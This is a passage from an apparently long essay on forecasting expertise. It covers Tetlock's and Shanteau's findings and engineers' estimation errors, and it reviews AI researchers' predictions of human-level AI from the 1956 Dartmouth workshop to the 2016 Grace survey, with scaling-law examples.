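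Nurses in one intensive care unit met both conditions because the early signs of infection were there and the nurses had seen many sick babies. They could spot life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. A trader's hunch about a share price doesn't meet both conditions, because if public information could predict the price, the price would already reflect it. The conditions do allow some uncertainty. Poker players can't know the next card, but good bets pay off over enough hands that players can learn which bets are good.

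An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for this test. Kahneman and Klein argue that people can't tell whether a hunch comes from real skill, because it feels much the same either way. They also found that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Financial analysts, for example, may judge well whether a firm will succeed but not whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman thought this made professionals overconfident, since they get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks, while the feedback on their long-term judgements is late, sparse and ambiguous. AI builders likewise get plenty of feedback on their engineering but little on their forecasts of AGI.

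In Klein's experience, engineers and weather forecasters usually refuse to give opinions outside their competence, which is a reason to trust engineers more. A structural engineer, for example, will send a client to a colleague who knows a different material better. This may be because their work has standard methods and their mistakes have direct consequences. But an AI engineer who predicts the wrong date for AGI faces no consequence comparable to a bridge collapsing.

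The psychologist James Shanteau argued in *Competence in experts* (1992) that researchers disagreed about how good experts are because they had studied different kinds of task. He listed astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and livestock judges among the experts who perform well, and stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts among those who perform poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. Experts tend to do well when they judge things rather than behaviour, when the task repeats, when feedback and objective measures are available, and when they can break the problem into parts.

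In *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997), Stewart, Roebber and Bosart compared how accurately the same weather forecasters predicted temperature and rain. They found that accuracy differed much more between tasks than between forecasters. If the same is true in AI, the accuracy of a forecast will depend more on the question a planner asks than on which engineer answers it.

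The table applies the most relevant of Shanteau's criteria to three things a builder might judge.

| | Debugging a training run | Predicting next year's model | Dating AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the builder has to judge | Code, data and chips | Mostly technology, plus rivals' plans | Technology, investors and governments |
| Repetition | Many faults in a large run | A few major models a year | No earlier case |
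| Feedback | Within hours or days | Within about a year | After years or decades, and open to dispute |
| Objective measures | Loss curves, error logs, repeat runs | Smaller runs and benchmarks | None that everyone accepts |
| Breaking the problem into parts | Easy, by testing one part at a time | Partly possible | Possible, but the list of parts may be incomplete |
| Trust in an experienced builder's hunch | High | Moderate | Low |

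An engineer who suspects a faulty chip can replace it and see by the afternoon whether the fault has gone. After several years, that engineer may have tested hundreds of hunches. Someone predicting next year's AI models gets perhaps a few dozen results in a career, and the methods keep changing. There are no results for AGI. AI Impacts reached a similar view from Shanteau's criteria in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), though it had not looked into the criteria in depth and still thought experts' predictions could be fairly informative.

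These conditions apply to intuition. They matter less when an AGI forecast is a calculation, because other people can check a calculation, however little practice its author has had. But the final number often comes from intuition. Jørgensen (2007), in *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort*, describes how software engineers divide a project into activities quite explicitly, then estimate the work each will take with phrases like "I feel that". A builder can likewise list the abilities that AI still lacks but have only a feeling about how long each will take.

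### Tetlock's political experts

Philip Tetlock, who later co-led the Good Judgment Project, tested political forecasters for about twenty years, starting in the mid-1980s. He recruited 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among them.

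Dan Gardner and Tetlock give the total as about 28,000 predictions in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), while Journal of Accountancy gives 82,361. The larger number is about three times the smaller, so it probably counts the probability of each outcome separately.

On average, the experts did only slightly better than someone who gave each outcome a one-third chance, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Tetlock says in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that only about 70% of the things to which they gave a 90% chance happened. Experts forecasting within their specialty were about as accurate as those forecasting outside it. Both groups easily beat undergraduates at Berkeley, so some knowledge helped, but Gardner and Tetlock think the benefit stops at about the level of an attentive reader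 of a good newspaper. They think doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes add predictive value "disconcertingly close to zero".

In Tetlock's research, famous experts made less accurate forecasts than obscure ones. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) overstates this by calling fame the one consistent difference he found. Gardner and Tetlock say the main difference was in how people thought. The more accurate experts, whom Tetlock called foxes, drew on many ideas, expressed doubt and often said "however". The others, whom he called hedgehogs, applied one big idea to everything and were much more confident. *Expert political judgment* (Tetlock, 2006) reports a correlation of 0.28 between balanced thinking and staying out of the limelight, a real but weak relationship that accounts for about 8% of the variation between people. A well-known builder may still be right, but a planner shouldn't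 treat fame as a sign of accuracy.

Tetlock's *The problem with punditry* describes ten-year forecasts, made between 1985 and 2005, in which hedgehogs overestimated the chances of both good and bad outcomes. Optimists gave an average chance of 65% to good outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time. If every forecaster had given their group's average, the Brier scores (lower is better) would be about 0.38 for the optimists and 0.44 for the pessimists. Someone who knew only how often these outcomes happen could have scored about 0.13 and 0.11 by giving those frequencies every time.

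AI builders can be hedgehogs whether they expect AGI soon or much later. One may believe that more computing power will solve everything, and another that language models can never reason. Whether they change their minds helps show if they are hedgehogs. When events proved them wrong, Tetlock's foxes shifted their views by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and his hedgehogs by 19%.

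Foxes can assign too much probability to detailed scenarios, which people often use when thinking about AI. Tetlock asked some experts about the possible break-up of Canada. Their probabilities added up to 100% when the question was simple, but when he divided the future into many specific scenarios, the total averaged 158%, and 209% for foxes. Imagining a path to an event makes it seem likelier, and a builder can imagine many paths to AGI in detail.

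LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter summary of Tetlock's book, reports that people who did well on short-term questions also did well on long-term ones and on questions outside their field. Forecasting skill therefore seems to carry over between subjects better than knowledge of a subject carries over to forecasting. So an engineer's record on short-term questions is worth checking, even if those questions have little to do with AGI.

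The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Tetlock was too hard on the experts. As Collins explains, Tetlock asked difficult questions and offered only sensible answers, which helped the random guesser by ruling out absurd predictions, such as an economy growing a millionfold. Caplan also argued on Econlib (2005) that overconfidence about controversial questions doesn't make experts overconfident about the core findings of their field. This is a good defence of economists, but it doesn't help an engineer predict when AGI will arrive, because that question is highly controversial. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock calls it a dangerous misreading to take his book as a reason to ignore experts.

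### Academic standing and accuracy

Political experts might do badly because politics is unusually hard to predict. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) tested experts' predictions in a more controlled setting. They paid thousands of people online to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, and varied the payment or the encouragement. They then asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work under 15 of these arrangements.

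Professors were no more accurate than junior academics, and highly cited researchers were no more accurate than those with few citations. Working in the relevant field made no difference either. As a group, the experts predicted the size of each effect better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the arrangements from best to worst.

The average of all the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones. Tetlock found that even the hedgehogs' average forecast beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. This suggests that a planner should average the AGI dates that several builders predict, early and late, rather than look for the most distinguished builder. But averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person, so any bias the builders all share will remain.

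A larger study supports most of this. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field didn't help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. Some people did well across many studies, which again suggests that forecasting is partly a separate skill.

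UCLA Anderson Review, however, describes forecasting tournaments in which social scientists who had published on a topic predicted it better than those who hadn't. Thinking of themselves as experts on the topic didn't help. The two findings may be compatible, since having published on the exact question is much narrower than having expertise in a field. For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably published work on measuring and extrapolating progress, which few famous builders have done.

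### Engineers' estimates of their own projects

If engineers have a talent for prediction, it should show when they estimate their own work, but people in general are bad at such estimates. Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for the tendency to underestimate how long one's own plans will take, despite knowing that similar plans ran late. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55. Even when they imagined everything going as badly as it possibly could, they predicted an average of only 49 days. Buehler and his colleagues also found that people don't underestimate how long other people will take.

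Professional programmers make a similar mistake. Moløkken and Jørgensen found in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* that 60% to 80% of software projects run over, by an average of 30% to 40%. Programmers are also too sure of their estimates. When they give a range that they think is 90% likely to contain the actual effort, it does only 60% to 70% of the time, according to Jørgensen.

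Better feedback should help, if Kahneman and Klein are right. Gruschke and Jørgensen, in *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, tested this with five skilled students and ten professionals. Before each of a series of small programming tasks, participants estimated the effort and the chance that their estimate would be close. They learned the result straight after the task. Most were overconfident at the start and remained so at the end. The tasks took only a few days, which may have been too short for much learning, and fifteen people is a small sample. But the result suggests that regular tasks and quick feedback aren't always enough. Improvement seemed to require an explicit method for judging uncertainty, such as counting how often earlier estimates had been close.

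Being a better programmer may even make someone more overconfident. In earlier work that Gruschke and Jørgensen cite, teams were more overconfident when at least one member claimed very high knowledge.

According to InfoQ, however, underestimates are most common when firms compete for a contract on price. They may disappear or even turn into overestimates when companies develop software for their own use. Part of the average overrun therefore comes from customers choosing the most optimistic bid, rather than from how engineers think.

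The planning fallacy explains only a small part of the disagreement about AGI. If a builder predicts AGI in three years and the work takes 35% longer, it arrives after about four. That adds about one year, while Hassabis's date and the LEAP panel's are two decades apart. The correction also assumes that the builder knows what the work consists of. Gruschke and Jørgensen compare software with building construction, where a simple formula based on floor area and height predicted the cost of some Hong Kong buildings to within 7%. Similar formulas for software were wrong by 44% on average, because nobody knows a program's size in advance as precisely as an architect knows a floor area. AGI forecasters have no comparable measure of the work to put into a formula.

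### When experts were too pessimistic

Experts on energy technology made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared experts' forecast ranges for the cost of six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. They also tested four statistical models that extrapolated from past costs or from how much of each technology the world had produced. The models' ranges were much more likely than the experts' to contain the actual cost, and their central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. But nearly all the methods, human and statistical, underestimated progress.

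The specialists probably understood the technology well. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and markets had changed the whole energy sector in ways that neither the experts nor the past data captured. For example, governments subsidised solar panels, factories grew to meet the demand, and the larger factories made panels cheaper. A chemist who knows why a solar cell loses energy has no special insight into these changes. Similarly, AI builders could predict dates that are too late if investment grows faster than they assume.

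Simple extrapolation beat the experts on politics and energy costs. Results in software are more mixed. Jørgensen found that experts were more accurate than formal models in 10 of 16 studies. The experts often knew things that weren't in the models, such as which programmer would do the work and whether that person had done something similar before. Inside knowledge seems to help most with a particular project that is about to begin.

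### Trespassing on other fields

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) introduced the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgement in a field where they lack competence. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and insisted that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Trespassers may lack the other field's evidence or the skill to interpret it, but success in their own field makes them feel competent outside it. They often can't see their mistakes because noticing them would take the knowledge they lack.

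Many important questions need evidence from several fields, so anyone who answers one alone has to judge matters outside their expertise. Ballantyne calls this trespassing, but he doesn't conclude that people should stick to their own subjects. The date of AGI is one of these questions, so builders, economists and superforecasters all trespass when they predict it. Trespassing is therefore no reason for a planner to prefer one group's dates to another's, though each group has reason to widen its range.

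Outsiders sometimes see what specialists miss. Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani (2010) provide better evidence. They studied 166 scientific problems that companies had been unable to solve and had then offered to more than 12,000 outside scientists. The further a problem was from a solver's own field, the more likely that solver was to submit the winning solution.

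The companies in these contests could test each solution and throw away the ones that failed, so bad ideas did no harm as long as one worked. Forecasting is different because nobody can test AGI dates in advance. An outsider's argument can still be valuable, because other people can examine it, but there is little reason to trust a date an outsider gives without one. Combining fields may work better than choosing between them, since UCLA Anderson Review reports that teams with members from several disciplines made better forecasts.

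### What builders can predict

Builders can answer that Tetlock's experts had no laws of politics to work from, while AI has regularities that researchers have measured. Scaling laws, for example, are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used. A language model with a lower loss gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next.

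In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as models grew, across more than seven orders of magnitude of computing power. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain at any scale, because nobody can predict text perfectly. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. With ten times as much computing power, N and D can each grow by a factor of about 3.2, which lowers the loss to about 1.86.

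OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how researchers used this method to predict the model's final loss accurately from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth as much computing power. Political experts have never had a comparable tool. The method also meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because researchers can check the curve on small models every week.

Scaling laws have needed correction, however. Kaplan's version implied that a laboratory with ten times the computing power should make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's team found that model size and data should grow equally, and their model, trained on more data, beat one four times its size. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI reanalysed Hoffmann's results and got noticeably different constants. A scaling law predicts the loss well if the method stays the same, but developers keep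 improving their methods, so extrapolating from today's curve can also be too pessimistic.

Builders also see models earlier than the public, sometimes by months. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the public first saw it in March 2023. This early access mainly helps builders forecast what the next model will do.

Scaling laws relate a model's loss to computing power, but they contain no dates. Someone who controls a laboratory's spending may know that it will have ten times as much computing power in 18 months, and can then use the laws to forecast loss at that date. But control can also give a builder misleading feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.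 Similarly, a chief executive who predicts that AI will pass a certain test, then assigns a team to make it pass, may gain undeserved confidence in predictions about outcomes that no team can bring about.

With all three advantages, a builder can predict next year's loss very well. But the loss doesn't determine what a model can do. In the example above, when the loss falls from 1.94 to 1.86, the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14.4% to 15.5%. A builder can't tell from that change whether the model can now run a laboratory experiment.

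Forecasting is difficult partly because abilities can appear suddenly even when the underlying improvement is smooth. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task 11% of the time. At 90% per step, that rises to 35%, and at 97%, to 74%. An engineer who knew the accuracy per step could predict this, but for most real work nobody knows how many steps there are or which ones are hardest.

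OpenAI had mixed results when it tried to predict GPT-4's abilities. It forecast the model's success on most of a set of programming problems quite accurately, using models with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But on a test of whether a model can recognise that a bet was wise even though it lost, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The software around a model can also matter as much as the model itself. Nvidia achieved a perfect score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games using Claude Opus 5, with no change in the model's loss.

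The step from predicting particular abilities to predicting AGI is harder still, because it requires knowing which abilities are missing and whether present methods can supply them. Predicting AGI's effect on work is a further step. Hinton misjudged this step with radiologists, and scaling laws would not have helped him, because they don't describe how hospitals use AI.

A planner who can question an AI engineer should ask for more than a date for AGI. The engineer could also predict what loss the next model will reach, which tasks it will complete that today's model can't, and which of those tasks people will pay for it to do a year later. These predictions could be checked well before AGI arrives. They would also show at which step the engineer begins to rely on guesswork rather than calculation.

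## What AI researchers predicted about AI from 1956 to 2021

AI researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and the deadlines of their earliest predictions passed long ago. These predictions are evidence of how well people forecast a technology they are building, unlike Kelvin's remarks on flight and Tetlock's political questions. The famous predictions gave dates that were much too early. But people quote them partly because they were wrong, and most early AI researchers never published a date.

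### The founders

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The organisers were John McCarthy, a mathematician; Marvin Minsky, who worked on neural networks; Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's first mass-produced computer; and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They wanted ten people to spend two months in 1956 finding out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves.

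The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop predicted "a significant advance" on one or more problems in AI, though people sometimes retell this as a promise to build a thinking machine in one summer. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought a program that proved theorems in logic, which might count as one, though they had written most of it beforehand. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, was disappointed with the workshop, and said fifty years later that AI had turned out to be harder than they thought.

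*AI prediction case study 1* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2013) argues that the Dartmouth organisers' optimism was reasonable at the time. Some of them had built working computers or programming languages, so they had direct feedback about what computers could do. Computers already did mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, and nobody had strong reason to suspect that understanding English would be much harder. The one warning sign was that Rochester's IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected such machines to think had to assume that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) concludes that the Dartmouth proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate available, but was wildly inaccurate.

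Simon and Newell made four ten-year predictions that are easier to score. They appear in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the published version of a talk Simon gave to operations researchers in November 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them.

| Prediction for 1967 | When it came true | How late |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | 1997 | 30 years |
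| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Arguably 1996 | 29 years |
| A computer will write music that critics find aesthetically valuable | Arguably the 1990s | About 30 years |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them | It hasn't | At least 59 years |

Only the chess prediction came true on an undisputed date, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. But people had already proposed the conjecture, so the proof counts only if "discover" is read generously.

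A lenient grader could say that Simon's music prediction was already true when he made it, since he told his audience that a computer in Illinois was composing and that a competent judge found the result interesting. EMI, a program by the composer David Cope, is a better candidate for fulfilling the prediction. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook its imitation of Bach for Bach's own work. But Sullivan (1997), in *Music*, quotes another researcher who thought EMI was best described as computer-assisted composition.

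The original wording also matters for the psychology prediction. Conversable Economist's copy ends with "or of qualitative statements", which would cover nearly every theory in psychology. The published sentence limits these to statements about computer programs, which most psychological theories still are not.

Simon and Newell were right about the direction of progress on at least three of their four predictions, and each of those three took about four times as long as they expected, if the Robbins proof counts. This factor is a poor basis for correcting their other dates, because the three late predictions came from a single talk and rested on the same mistaken idea of how hard thinking is.

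Simon's best-known prediction is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to his 1965 book. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early predictions for Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face.

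That context weakens Simon's technical claim only slightly. He predicted both that machines would be able to do all human work and that people would still have jobs. These predictions are compatible because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines do every job better, as long as the machines' lead is smaller in those jobs. By 1980, people still had jobs, but machines could not do all human work.

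The mathematician I. J. Good, who broke codes with Alan Turing during the war, stated his forecasts more carefully. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between 1972 and 1989. Like the LEAP organisers decades later, he attached a condition, in his case that it would happen within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. Good expected such a machine to design better machines, leading to an "explosion" of progress, and in 1962 he put the date at 1978.

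In 1965 I. J. Good said that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses anyone in every intellectual activity, would more likely than not exist by the end of the century. In 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years. His 1959 and 1970 forecasts concern slightly different machines, but after more than a decade of research his expected wait had grown from 20 years to 24, while his range had widened only from 17 years to 20.

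### What Minsky did and didn't say

The most embarrassing early prediction may not be genuine. Darrach (1970), in a Life magazine article about a robot, quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics.

Minsky denied saying this. According to histories that Muehlhauser cites, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal when the article came out, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation made up. There are good reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many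 of the quotations were imaginary or out of context.

Minsky's account of what he believed in 1970 is also uncertain. He later said he had agreed with McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest source Muehlhauser found for Minsky saying so is from 1981. McCarthy was giving a range of five to five hundred years by 1972, so the view was at least in circulation around 1970.

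Minsky's published predictions are safer to score than the *Life* quotation. In 1961, when he was 33, he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. He died in January 2016. In 1967 he was "convinced" that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that was wrong by the late 1990s. Minsky was too optimistic even without the *Life* quotation, but the timelines he published were decades long, not three to eight years.

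### The researchers who expected a long wait

Some of the optimists' most eminent colleagues didn't share their views. Shannon had helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop and was probably better known than Minsky or Simon. In 1961 he said that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer that spread each function over many components, as the brain seems to. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He thought research on artificial neural networks was important, but didn't expect spectacular results from it for a decade or two. It took about five decades to produce systems that changed the whole field, so even Shannon may have been too optimistic about neural networks.

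At the same 1961 discussion, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no computer expert. Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that an existing IBM computer with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. He also offered to bet that it could learn to read print faster than a person. Pierce asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

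The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who didn't build AI systems, published a harsh criticism of the field in 1965. Muehlhauser finds it impressively accurate about the methods of the time, as do Armstrong and colleagues. Muehlhauser thinks he would have sided with Shannon and Pierce if he had studied the question for more than 40 hours in the 1960s. With less time, and mostly optimists to talk to, he thinks he might have believed the optimists. He admits that this is hard to judge now that he knows what happened next.

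The best evidence of what ordinary researchers expected is a 1972 poll that asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Michie reported the poll in *Nature* in "Machines and the Theory of Intelligence" (1973) and warned that nobody had an objective basis for predicting the rate of progress. Muehlhauser gives the results as follows.

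| Time until human-level AI | Share of answers | Latest date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | None |

*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) puts the median answer at 50 years, longer than in nearly all surveys since. Grace notes that the poll seems to have offered only about five options, so someone who thought 35 years might have chosen 50. Even so, the typical respondent was far more cautious than Simon or Minsky. The median date of 2022 was too early if AGI has to meet the LEAP standard, but Agüera y Arcas would say that AGI had arrived by then.

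Grace counts 63 answers to this question. The main collection of early AI predictions has only eleven other predictions from before 1980, so anyone who judges the period by its famous quotations leaves out most of the evidence. But the poll can't show what a typical researcher would have said in 1957, because it took place fifteen years after Simon's talk, when researchers had already seen his deadline for a chess champion pass. Even in 1972, Simon's optimism wasn't unusual, since about a quarter of the answers were twenty years or less. Nobody asked the respondents how confident they were, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it isn't clear whether Michie ran the poll.

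After the early 1970s, researchers became much more careful. In the same collection, Muehlhauser found only three predictions of human-level AI published by individuals between 1971 and 1992. Companies spent heavily on AI in the 1980s, but mainly on expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. In 1984, researchers introduced the term "AI winter" to warn that expectations were too high. The field had evidently learned something from its mistakes, although predicting dates less often doesn't make anyone more accurate.

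### Legg's date of 2028

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, has kept nearly the same forecast for longer than any other prominent builder. In a 2011 interview with the writer Alexander Kruel, he gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050. In 2025, his median was still 2028. Hassabis's range, by contrast, has mostly stayed about the same number of years away.

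At the end of 2011 Legg also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all mostly learned. The closest match is probably Gato, a single network DeepMind released in May 2022 that could play Atari games, caption images, chat, and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato came more than two years late and didn't process sound, so the prediction was wrong, though much less so than Simon's or Minsky's.

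Legg's forecast is well stated and looks far more plausible now than it did in 2011, but it concerns a single event and hasn't resolved yet. Kruel's interviews alone produced 23 forecasts, so one of them could easily look good fifteen years later by luck. Legg's 50% estimate also allows for a long delay, and AGI arriving in 2040 would still fall within the range he gave.

### A study of 95 predictions, and its error

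*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the middle of any range. He and Sotala then compared the 62 predictions they judged to be from experts with the 33 from non-experts.

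Armstrong and Sotala found that 34% of expert predictions and 39% of non-expert predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. The two groups' predictions followed almost the same overall pattern, as did 15 older predictions that had already failed. They concluded that AI experts had no visible advantage in predicting dates. Their 2014 paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh repeated the finding, and people still cite it as evidence that expertise is useless for AI timelines.

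The comparison was a mistake. AI Impacts pointed out in 2016 that the public data recorded how each prediction had been made, but not who was an expert. Exactly 62 predictions were labeled "expert authority", which could mean that an expert gave a date without an argument or that a non-expert relied on experts. Predictions by AI researchers who explained their reasoning went into the other group.

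Five people, including Good, Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts. The non-experts also included Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, and the experts included Darrach, the Life journalist. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

AI Impacts found that only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, but about thirty more were doubtful for other reasons. The error therefore leaves the original claim unsupported but doesn't prove the opposite. The study came closer to comparing predictions that gave reasons with predictions that didn't, and the two groups had similar dates.

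Armstrong then regrouped an edited version of the data by type of forecaster. "AGI researchers" here means people working specifically on general intelligence, and "AI researchers" means the rest of the field.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All groups together | 36% | 22% |

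AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect AI in 10 to 25 years, and their answers were closer to those of futurists than to their own colleagues'. This may be partly because people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it. We can't tell from these figures which group was more accurate. AGI hadn't arrived when Armstrong and Sotala collected the predictions, so those whose dates had passed were wrong and the rest couldn't yet be judged.

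Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from the collection and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people Kruel interviewed. People in the same circle influence each other, so their forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

Two of the study's findings survive the error. Predictions made at about the same time often differed by fifty years or more, so most of them must be badly wrong whenever AGI arrives. And many people, whatever their background, chose dates 10 to 25 years ahead. (Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life, so the theory did badly.)

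A forecaster can keep predicting that AGI is twenty years away without being inconsistent. Suppose someone thinks AGI needs a breakthrough that has a 3.5% chance of happening each year, regardless of how long people have been trying. The chance that it still hasn't happened after 20 years is 0.965²⁰, or 49%, so the median forecast is always about twenty years ahead. The chance that it hasn't happened after fifty years is 17%, so fifty years without AGI should make this person suspect that the annual chance is lower, though it wouldn't rule out 3.5%. The founders' predictions are harder to defend, because they said they could already see how to build AGI.

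### The 2016 survey

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues avoided some of these problems by surveying machine-learning researchers who had published at either of the field's two main conferences. They got responses from 352 researchers, about 21% of those they contacted. The survey asked about 32 specific milestones as well as human-level AI, so people could check some of the forecasts within a few years.

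The answers about human-level AI depended heavily on the wording. Scott Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the median answer was 2061 when the survey asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2138 when it asked the same about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 77 years later. Alexander suspects that many respondents had never thought about the question and made up an answer. They may have been excellent at designing vision systems without having a considered view about AGI.

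Grace and colleagues reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that neither seniority nor citation count predicted a researcher's date for human-level AI. Region mattered much more, with researchers from Asia expecting it in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74. The survey doesn't show whether senior researchers are more accurate, because their forecasts can't be checked yet.

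In June 2023, Alexander graded the researchers' predictions for the 32 milestones. He found that they were about as likely to be too early as too late, and called their accuracy "mind-boggling". For example, the researchers had expected AI to write a high school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did.

In Alexander's table, 11 milestones had a median predicted date of 2023 or earlier, and five of them (45%) had happened. Of the 21 with later dates, six (29%) had happened too. The researchers were well calibrated overall, since about half of what they expected by 2023 had happened, but they were only slightly better than chance at picking which milestones would be reached by then. AI was ahead of schedule at writing code and answering open-ended questions, and behind at folding laundry and playing Angry Birds. The grades are also uncertain, because Alexander marked two of the six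 early successes, transcribing speech and building a 3D model from video, as still unachieved in another table in the same article.

The good calibration may have been partly luck. Alexander thinks people tend to give the same number of years whenever someone asks. A 2022 repeat of the survey fits that explanation, because many predicted dates had moved several years later despite rapid progress. An answer of "about six years" for an essay-writing AI was right in 2016 but would have been far too long in 2022.

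AI has since reached some of the milestones that were unmet in June 2023. The two with the latest median dates were in mathematics: proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals (2066), and matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a very difficult university mathematics competition (2051). In November 2025, about 25 years before the median date for the Putnam milestone, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best human score was 90.

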